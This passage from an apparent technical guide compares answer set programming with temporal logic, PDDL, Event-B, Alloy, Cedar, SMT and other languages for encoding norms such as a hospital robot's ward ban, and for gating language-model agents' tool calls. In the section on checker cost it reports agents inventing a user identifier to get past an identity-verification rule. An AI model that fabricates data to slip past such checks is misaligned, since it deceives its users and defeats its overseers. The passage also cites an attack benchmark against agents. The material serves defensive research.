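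However, the figures shouldn't be used as an estimate for ASP. They come from old models tested on one benchmark with three simple planning domains, though *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) still uses the benchmark. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low", which in their scheme means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially.

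One safeguard is to have people who know the norm write test cases, as described earlier. Another is to get two independent translations and use the solver to search for a situation where they disagree. For the two versions of the ward ban, the solver would find a situation with rounds in progress and no information about urgency. The nurse could then decide whether the robot may enter, without reading any ASP. This check would miss any mistake that both translations share, and shared mistakes are a real risk if the same model writes both.

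### The cost of blocking actions

Even with correct rules, blocking forbidden actions doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. In one version, a checker examined each action before the agent took it and stopped up to 94% of those that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks correctly and without breaking a rule.

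Many violations involved invented information. For example, agents made up a user identifier to get past the rule that they verify the customer's identity. Agents rarely recovered after the checker stopped an action, completing at most 21% of those tasks and almost none of the harder ones in the shop. Runs with a checker also used two to nearly three times as many tokens as runs without one.

This study didn't use ASP either. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with the rules in its prompt. After three failed attempts at an action, the system accepted the last one by default, which an ASP gate would not need to do. The 94% is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it in one place as a share of actions and in another as a share of episodes. A low success rate with a checker doesn't show that the checker caused it, since small models may also complete few such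 tasks safely without one.

Dantas and colleagues again rate the certainty as "Very Low", because the finding rests on one study in a narrow domain and no one has replicated the figures. Only one person did the original screening for their survey, and a repeated search found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

An ASP gate could address the problem of invented identifiers fairly directly by counting an identifier as verified only if the customer database has returned it. The gate in *NOMOS* likewise accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own output.

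Helping a blocked agent continue is harder than blocking it. A gate that only refuses leaves the agent to find another way, while Adam and Eiter's planner chooses a permitted action in place of the forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system for language-model agents that also replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its score for completed work from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C uses an SMT solver. An ASP planner that did the same over several steps would need a reliable model of what each tool does, and a tool's own description can't provide one if the supplier wants to conceal what the tool does.

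## Choosing between answer set programming and other specification languages

Most of the recent gates for language-model agents don't use ASP, and neither do most engineers who verify robots. Luckcuck and others surveyed formal methods for autonomous robots in 2019 and found that model checking was the most common approach. Dantas and colleagues' survey of August 2026 reviews similar methods for language-model agents. The right language depends mainly on what a designer needs to express or prove.

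The ward rule shows many of the differences. The robot must not enter the ward during rounds unless the sample is urgent:

```
forbidden :- rounds, not ab(ban).
ab(ban) :- urgent.
```

If the hospital adds a second exception, letting the robot in when a patient's alarm sounds, the ASP designer adds the line `ab(ban) :- alarm.` and leaves the other two unchanged. A designer who had started with `forbidden :- rounds, not urgent.` would have to edit that rule, so ASP has this advantage only if the designer leaves room for exceptions from the start.

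### Temporal logic and model checkers

In linear temporal logic (LTL), the ward rule is a single formula, with G for "always":

G((rounds ∧ ¬urgent) → ¬enter_ward)

The second exception changes it to

G((rounds ∧ ¬urgent ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬enter_ward).

In LTL, the designer can't leave the first formula in place and state the exception separately, because every formula in the specification has to hold and an extra one can only add restrictions. LTL's negation also differs from ASP's. In LTL, ¬urgent means that the sample is not urgent, and "urgent" must be either true or false in every state. An unlabelled sample therefore has to count as one or the other, unless the designer adds a third value for "unknown".

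A *model checker*, such as nuXmv or SPIN, explores the reachable states of a finite system and looks for a run that violates the formula. It needs no horizon, so a completed check covers runs of any length, including endless ones. Suppose the robot waits in the depot until the rounds end and then goes through the ward. The property F in_lab ("the robot eventually reaches the lab") fails, and the counterexample is a run in which the rounds never end. The weaker property F ¬rounds → F in_lab holds. The designer can see from the first result that the delivery depends on the doctors finishing, which would be less clear from a ten-step search.

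Another temporal logic, CTL, can express what remains possible. The formula AG EF in_depot requires that from every reachable state, some route leads back to the depot. It would fail if the robot could get locked in the ward. An ordinary ASP search looks for one bad trajectory. To find a violation of this formula, ASP would have to find a reachable state from which no trajectory returns to the depot, which would need saturation or explicit quantifiers.

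A model checker is usually the better tool for "eventually" properties of a finite system, although ASP can search for endless runs up to a bound and temporal ASP adds LTL's operators to ASP rules. ASP is better at working out which norms apply, given their defaults, exceptions and indirect effects. If there are few states, a designer can use both by having an ASP program compute the verdict on each action in each state and a model checker then check the robot's runs against those verdicts.

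### How likely is a violation?

Neither ASP nor ordinary model checking distinguishes a violation that happens daily from one that happens once a century. The probabilistic model checker PRISM does, and in its notation the ward rule becomes a limit on risk:

```
P<=0.001 [ F (rounds & !urgent & enter_ward) ]
```

This requires the probability of ever breaking the ban to be at most 0.001. The second exception adds `& !alarm` to the condition.

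Suppose the robot's sensor fails to detect rounds in progress one time in a hundred, and the robot then enters. Over 50 trips during rounds, the chance of at least one forbidden entry is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. An ASP check would find a run with a forbidden entry but would not calculate how likely it is.

PRISM also handles decisions made in several stages, using *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent acts, chance determines the result, and the agent acts again. In the earlier choice between the ward and the hall, the hall had an expected utility of 6, and the ward, which was crowded one time in five, had 4. Suppose the robot can first look into the ward, which lowers utility by 1, then go through if the ward is clear and use the hall otherwise. The expected utility is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2, so looking first is the best plan, but the probabilistic ASP framework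 from Azzolini and colleagues can't find it.

PRISM needs a probability for every chance event, so a precise answer may depend on guessed probabilities. It has no defaults or exceptions, so the designer has to work out the norms outside PRISM. P-log can express the norms and the probabilities in one program.

### Planning languages

The planning language PDDL describes actions by their preconditions and effects. The simplest way to include the ward rule is as a precondition:

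```
(:action enter-ward
  :precondition (and (in-depot)
                     (or (not (rounds)) (urgent)))
  :effect (and (in-ward) (not (in-depot))))
```

The second exception adds `(alarm)` to the list after `or`. Standard PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so a missing report of urgency leaves the ban in force, but a missing report of rounds removes it, which is the same problem as in ASP.

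PDDL's main advantage is its planners, which have developed good heuristics for long plans over decades of competitions. Many of them need no fixed horizon. Later versions of the language add durations and numerical quantities such as battery charge. Well-guided ASP planners can compete, but a PDDL planner is probably the better first choice for a designer who only wants a long plan quickly.

Like a hard constraint, a precondition doesn't distinguish forbidden moves from impossible ones. PDDL 3 gets around this with *preferences*, which a plan may violate for a penalty. But PDDL has no way to reason about the norms themselves. A designer can't use a PDDL planner to find out whether two norms conflict or which conclusions hold in every answer set. In ASP, the designer can answer both questions with the same rules used for planning.

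### The situation calculus and Golog

John McCarthy's *situation calculus* describes change in classical logic. The term do(*a*,*s*) stands for the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. Raymond Reiter solved the frame problem for many such descriptions with *successor state axioms*. For the robot's location, the axiom is

In(*r*, do(*a*,*s*)) ↔ *a* = go(*r*) ∨ (In(*r*,*s*) ∧ ¬∃*r*′ *a* = go(*r*′)).

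The robot is in room *r* after an action if the action took it there, or if it was there already and the action didn't move it. This axiom must list every way the location can change. If the hospital installs a lift that carries the robot, the designer has to rewrite the axiom, whereas in ASP they only have to add a rule for the lift.

The situation calculus doesn't require a fixed list of rooms or a horizon, so one can prove by induction that a property holds after any sequence of actions in any hospital that fits the axioms. A theorem prover may need help with such a proof, or may never finish. An ASP solver works on one finite hospital, but its search will end, given enough time and memory.

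Golog is a programming language based on the situation calculus. A Golog program for the delivery might be:

```
if rounds ∧ ¬urgent then go(hall); go(store)
else go(ward) endIf;
go(lab)
```

The second exception adds `∧ ¬alarm` to the test. Golog programs can also leave choices open, and the interpreter looks for choices that let the program finish. This suits designers who know roughly what the robot should do and want the computer to fill in the details. Plain ASP has no loops or procedures, although researchers have encoded Golog-style programs in it to guide planners. The Golog program follows the ward rule but doesn't state it, so designers still need a separate check to show that the robot obeys the ban.

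### Refinement and proof with Event-B and TLA+

Event-B describes a system as a set of events, each with a *guard* that must be true before the event can happen. The guard for entering the ward is

rounds = FALSE ∨ urgent = TRUE.

The designer starts with a simple model like this and adds detail in stages, a process engineers call *refinement*. At each stage, the tools generate conditions for the designer to prove. Proving them all establishes that the detailed model does nothing the simpler one forbids.

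Refinement can expose assumptions. The real robot can't observe the rounds directly, so a more detailed model might let it enter when the timetable is clear. To prove that this refines the first model, the designer needs the condition

timetable = clear ⇒ rounds = FALSE.

If the doctors' rounds can change before the timetable is updated, the condition cannot be proved, and the designer learns that the robot's obedience depends on the timetable. But an ASP program that used the timetable as its only source for `rounds` would still pass every check.

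The second exception adds `∨ alarm = TRUE` to the first model's guard. The old detailed robot still refines the new model, because every entry it makes is still allowed. But it won't use the new permission until the designer changes the detailed robot too.

TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, also supports refinement and proof, and its model checker TLC can test small instances automatically. The ward action in TLA+ is:

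```
EnterWard == /\ loc = "depot"
             /\ (~rounds \/ urgent)
             /\ loc' = "ward"
             /\ UNCHANGED <<rounds, urgent>>
```

The prime in `loc'` marks the next value. For the second exception, the designer writes `\/ alarm` in the second condition and adds `alarm` to the last line. Without `alarm` in the last line, the specification would let the alarm take any value after the move. In TLA+, the designer therefore deals with the frame problem by listing what stays the same. In Event-B, variables that an event doesn't mention keep their values, and ASP achieves the same with the inertia rule.

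Event-B and TLA+ suit software that must be correct for any number of robots, or that engineers will develop in stages from an abstract design, but engineers have to find invariants and guide the proofs. Anthem can prove some ASP programs equivalent for every horizon, but ASP has no comparable method for developing a design by refinement.

### Alloy, the closest in method

Alloy describes a system with relations, such as which doors connect which rooms. Its analyser translates the description into a propositional problem for a chosen number of objects and passes it to a satisfiability solver. This is close to grounding and solving in ASP, and both communities rely on the small-scope hypothesis. In Alloy 6, which added temporal operators, one can write:

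```
assert ward_ban {
  always ((rounds and not urgent)
          implies not enter_ward)
}
check ward_ban for 5 but 10 steps
```

The last line searches for a counterexample with up to five objects of each kind and up to ten steps. As in LTL, the second exception becomes `and not alarm` inside the condition.

The important difference is that Alloy lets an atom be true without a fact or rule to support it. Unless the designer added a constraint against it, Alloy would accept the set {`request`, `rounds`, `urgent`, `enter`} for the first ward program, even though nothing establishes that the delivery is urgent. This helps when searching for faults, because the analyser covers both urgent and routine samples without the designer having to specify them. But it is dangerous in planning, because the solver can set `urgent` to true to allow a shorter route.

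Alloy's notation for relations is compact, and its analyser displays counterexamples as diagrams, which helps in the early stages of a design. ASP is better when norms have layers of defaults. It is also better when the solver must rank solutions, because standard Alloy has no equivalent of weak constraints.

### Checking what an agent believed

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent program stores the agent's beliefs and goals explicitly and selects plans from a library that a programmer has written. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and others developed a model checker for such programs, called Agent Java PathFinder. Its properties can refer to beliefs. With B for "the robot believes", the ward rule becomes

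G((B rounds ∧ ¬B urgent) → ¬enter_ward).

If the robot's sensor misses the rounds and the robot enters, this property still holds, but the earlier LTL formula about the actual rounds fails. An investigator can therefore tell whether the robot decided badly or had bad information. The expression ¬B urgent resembles ASP's `not urgent`, since both hold when the robot has no information about urgency.

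The checker executes the real agent program under different combinations of incoming information. An ASP check covers a model of the agent's action policy, so a mistake in the model can cause the check to miss a fault in the program. But executing the program is slow, and the number of combinations grows quickly. For the second exception, the designer adds `∧ ¬B alarm` to the property and usually writes a new plan for responding to the alarm. An ASP planner could compute that plan, which is one reason to use the planner as a module inside a BDI agent, as Dyoub and colleagues recommend.

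### Continuous time and real numbers

Standard ASP supports integers but not real numbers, and grounding makes even integers computationally demanding. If a timer counts the seconds in an hour, a rule that compares two arbitrary times can have 3,600<sup>2</sup> instances, or about 13 million.

Some extensions leave the numbers to a separate solver. In clingo-dl, a limit of 30 minutes between leaving the depot and reaching the lab is one line:

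```
&diff { arrive - leave } <= 1800.
```

The solver treats the two times as unknown quantities instead of listing their possible values. The system s(CASP), which checked the infusion pump's requirements, can reason about real numbers. Both extensions handle simple linear relations well, but problems with complicated physics need other tools.

*Signal temporal logic* adds real-valued signals and time limits to LTL. With time in minutes, two duties that AOPL can't state directly become

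G(request → F<sub>[0,30]</sub> delivered) and G(temperature < 8).

It can also measure how close a run came to failing. If the sample reached 7.4 degrees at its warmest, the second property held with a margin of 0.6 degrees. An ASP program that only determines whether `too_warm` holds does not record this margin.

Timed automata, which UPPAAL can check, add real-valued clocks to a finite system. Provers for *hybrid systems* can also reason about motion described by differential equations. Suppose the robot moves at speed *v*, can brake at rate *b*, and is at distance *d* from a person. It can stop in time if *v*<sup>2</sup> ≤ 2*bd*. At 2 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. A hybrid-systems prover can show that a controller preserves this inequality at every moment and for every speed, whereas an ordinary ASP program could test only the speeds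 and moments that the designer listed.

A practical way to divide the work is to prove the braking controller safe with one of these tools and let the ASP program choose among destinations, assuming that the controller will prevent collisions.

### One set of norms in seven systems

The languages' performance has to be compared separately from their expressiveness. *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms* (Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues, 2023) does this by encoding the same contract in seven systems. The contract licenses a product for evaluation. The licensee must not publish the results without approval, must remove them if it does, and must publish them if someone has commissioned an independent evaluation. Four of the contract's eight norms override others, and the duty to remove the results compensates for breaking the ban on publishing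 them.

A program generated random cases in which each action had a 50% chance of having happened. The systems then had to find every violation that the licensee hadn't compensated for. These are the times in seconds on an ordinary PC:

| System | Approach | 10 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clingo | ASP | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| DLV2 | ASP | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| DLV | ASP with groups of rules that override each other | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.097 |
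| SHACL | Rules over graph data | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| SPINdle | Defeasible logic without variables | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.187 |
| PROLEG | Prolog for legal reasoning | 0.398 | 0.631 | 1.374 |
| Arg2P | Structured argumentation | 398 | 1,040 | 1,927 |

With up to 200 cases, the three ASP systems remained the fastest, and DLV2 led. Robaldo and colleagues then kept the number of cases at 10 and copied the norms up to 200 times, for a total of 1,600 norms. In this test, clingo was the fastest, and DLV2 was slower than even SHACL. The researchers explain that adding cases mainly increases the work of grounding, where DLV2 is strong, while adding norms mainly increases the work of solving, where clingo is strong. PROLEG and SPINdle each needed more than 15 seconds for the largest set of norms.

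These results favour ASP, but at 50 cases five of the seven systems finished in under a fifth of a second, so few users would notice the difference between them. The copied norms also never interact with one another, unlike the articles of a real law. PROLEG and Arg2P were producing explanations, which the other systems don't provide, whereas SPINdle's times exclude grounding, which a separate program did, and the ASP times exclude converting the data into facts. The test covered a single moment, so it didn't assess planning or checking behaviour over time. Developers of several of the competing systems co-wrote the study, which makes deliberate favouritism towards one of them less likely.

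ASP was less convenient for writing the norms. The ASP version needed a special predicate for each exception, and Robaldo and colleagues found it simpler to state that one rule overrides another, as SPINdle, PROLEG and DLV allow. PROLEG originally used default negation too, but its developers replaced it after feedback from lawyers and law students. AOPL's `prefer` statements also let one rule override another.

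ASP did better at detecting violations because two general rules covered every obligation and prohibition, while SPINdle and Arg2P needed a separate rule for each action. The duty to remove published results was awkward to encode in every language, since each needed an extra rule to recognise that the licensee had complied.

### Authorising one action at a time

A gate for a language-model agent usually has an easier problem than a planner, because it only has to decide whether the proposed tool call may go ahead. Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon, is for decisions of this kind. The ward ban in Cedar is:

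```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"enter",
        resource == Room::"ward")
when { context.rounds }
unless { context.urgent };
```

A separate `permit` policy must allow entry in general, because Cedar denies anything that no policy permits. Since a `forbid` policy always overrides a `permit` policy, the designer can't add the second exception as another permission and has to add `unless { context.alarm }` to the ban.

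Missing information can be more dangerous in Cedar than in ASP. If a request has no value for `urgent`, evaluating this policy during rounds causes an error. Cedar ignores policies that cause errors, so the ban no longer applies and the general permission lets the robot in. In ASP, `not urgent` would hold, so the ban would still apply. Cedar's validator can catch the problem beforehand if the designer declares which values every request must contain.

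Cedar's simplicity also makes policies easy to analyse. *NOMOS* describes work by Mondl and others in which a language model translates an agent's instructions into Cedar policies. Cedar's analyser reports policies that conflict or can never apply, and the model then revises them. To test coverage, Mondl and others replayed the recorded actions of medical agents against the resulting policies.

The ward norms, with their layered exceptions, don't need a search either, because they contain no choices or loops through negation. They are no harder to run than a program in Datalog, a simpler logic programming language. FORGE, another system that *NOMOS* describes, uses a language model to translate policies into Datalog. On six selected customer service tasks, it raised the share of successful trials from 58% to 98%. The result is encouraging for rule-based gates in general, but six selected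 tasks are too few to predict how FORGE would do elsewhere.

### Gates without a solver

The compiler in *NOMOS* is simpler still. A language model extracts rules from a written policy, and each rule names some tools and one condition from a fixed list. An ordinary program then checks the rules and enforces them in microseconds. *NOMOS* argues against more complex methods on the grounds that their builders haven't measured which defects they prevent or how much of the complexity is necessary.

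Its own measurements show that some checking is essential. Of the rules extracted from an airline's policy, 37% had structural faults. From a shop's policy, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool, including those that perform authentication, until the agent had authenticated the customer. Comparing lists of names was enough to find and repair such faults. With the repaired rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the total number of state-changing calls fell from 353 to 116. For the shop, the share that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

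The checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other's tools. If looking up a customer requires confirmation and confirmation requires looking up the customer, each rule passes on its own but the agent can do neither. An ASP planner could detect this conflict by searching for any sequence of calls that completes the task. The search could run once, when someone changes the policy, and the fast gate could still make the decisions.

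### Rules about the order of actions

Many tool policies concern what must have happened earlier. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe the small language that Agent-C provides for such rules. In that language, the ward rule could be roughly:

```
before(
  enter_ward(sample=s), state(rounds()) == true,
  r:read_label(sample=s), output(r) == "urgent"
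)
```

During rounds, the agent may enter only if it has already read the sample's label and found it urgent. If it hasn't read the label, it may not enter. The second exception changes the condition on the first line so that the rule applies only when no alarm is sounding.

Agent-C translates these rules into constraints for an SMT solver, which combines propositional search with theories of numbers, text and other data. It checks each call as the language model generates it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate that part again, up to a retry limit. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance to the rules on customer service tasks rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. For open-weight models, conformance averaged 38% without a guardrail, 82% with the earlier system AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C.

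Kamath and colleagues use SMT because the solver can reuse earlier work as the record of calls grows. Clingo can also solve incrementally, so this doesn't rule out ASP. SMT has a clearer advantage when rules compare amounts of money or pieces of text that nobody can list in advance.

Its weakness is again in defaults. The ward rule in SMT notation is

```
(assert (=> (and rounds (not urgent)) (not enter)))
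```

If nothing fixes the value of `urgent`, the solver can make it true and find the call acceptable. The designer must either supply every value or have the solver check whether the call *could* break the rule, instead of whether it could satisfy it. Ishay and Lee's models struggled with default rules in this setting. *NOMOS* describes other work in which Winston and others also check every tool call with an SMT solver but keep a person involved in translating the policy.

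### Proving ordinary code correct

A company may prefer rules in a language its programmers already use. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a Python function and, separately, a contract that the function must satisfy. For the ward, the two parts might be:

```
def may_enter(rounds: bool, urgent: bool) -> bool:
    Ensures(Implies(rounds and not urgent,
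                    not Result()))
    return not rounds or urgent
```

The `Ensures` line is the contract, and the last line is the implementation. The program verifier Nagini tries to prove that the code meets the contract for all inputs. If someone adds the alarm exception to the code but not to the contract, the proof fails and exposes the mismatch. An ASP program states the behaviour only once, so the exception is easier to add, but an unintended one is easier to miss.

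In a benchmark of attacks on agents, 51.9% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. VeriGuard also raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 42.1% to 63.3%. It isn't clear how much the proofs contributed. A plain language-model guardrail also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification.

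The proof shows only that the function meets its contract, and a person must check the contract because a language model wrote it. Another language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's messages at run time. If that model extracts "urgent" from a message that says "routine", the verified function will return the wrong answer even though its proof is valid.

### When the data or the users decide

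The format of the data can matter more than the logic when choosing a language. Many organisations store information in RDF, a standard that represents data as a graph of linked statements. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) checks RDF data directly, while clingo requires the data to be converted into facts first. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) considers this conversion impractical for very large datasets because of the time it adds. DLV2 can connect to graph databases, which reduces the problem.

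SHACL's standard checks are less convenient for exceptions. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a language model to translate a university's policies into SHACL. It classified 86.9% of 443 rules correctly as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, but its output records that one rule overrides another only as a note for a later program to use. If the ward rule went through the same process, a standard SHACL check would still report an urgent delivery as a violation. A second exception would only add another note. Robaldo and colleagues avoided this by using SHACL's extension for rules, which can test whether an exception is absent, but they had to specify the order in which the rules run.

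The translation's accuracy also depended on the style of the text. On lease contracts, a combined accuracy score fell from 0.81 to 0.37, largely because leases express permissions with phrases such as "shall be entitled", while the translator had learned to identify permissions by the word "may".

When norms come from laws and contracts, the main difficulty may be finding a language that lawyers and programmers can share. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes eFLINT, a layer for programmers beneath a simpler notation for legal experts. eFLINT separates what someone can physically do, what they may do, and what they have the *power* to change in other people's rights or duties. Suppose a nurse lifts the ward's quarantine without permission. If she has the power to lift it,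 the quarantine ends, but she has broken a norm. Otherwise it continues, and the robot must still stay out. In ASP, the designer would have to build this distinction from ordinary atoms.

Eleven software systems use eFLINT, one of them in a service that an industrial partner runs. One of eFLINT's two main implementations uses the ASP solver clingo for reasoning, so the language isn't really a rival to ASP. Van Binsbergen and colleagues wanted an intermediate language that could connect several higher-level notations to several solvers. eFLINT doesn't yet support probabilities or continuous clocks, so a designer who needs those needs another language.

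### Matching the language to the need

Many projects will need two of these languages, for example ASP to select a plan and a hybrid-systems prover to check the brakes. Each extra language adds a translation that someone has to get right, so a second language is worth adding only for a property that the first can't handle.

| What the designer needs | Where to start | What ASP offers |
|---|---|---|
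| Norms with layered exceptions, and a search for conflicts and gaps | ASP, perhaps through AOPL | Its strongest use |
| Plans ranked by the norms they break | ASP | Weak constraints |
| Long plans, or actions with durations | PDDL | Competitive with guidance, but grounding limits it |
| "Eventually" properties and endless runs | LTL or CTL with a model checker | Bounded search, or temporal ASP |
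| The probability of a violation | PRISM | P-log and related extensions, for small problems |
| A procedure with some choices left open | Golog | Possible encodings, but no built-in procedures |
| Proof for any number of objects, or a design developed in stages | Event-B or TLA+ | Anthem, for some equivalence proofs |
| Quick exploration of a design's structure | Alloy | Similar search, with defaults and optimisation |
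| Separating a bad decision from a false belief | BDI model checking | Possible if the designer models beliefs explicitly |
| Clocks, temperatures or motion | Timed automata, signal temporal logic or a hybrid-systems prover | clingo-dl or s(CASP), for simpler cases |
| Fast decisions on single tool calls | Cedar, Datalog or ordinary code | Useful for checking the rules in advance |
| Rules about the order of tool calls | Agent-C | Comparable rules, with the order of calls as facts |
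| Checks on large RDF datasets | SHACL | DLV2's database connections |
| Legal norms that involve powers as well as permissions | eFLINT | The solver behind one implementation |
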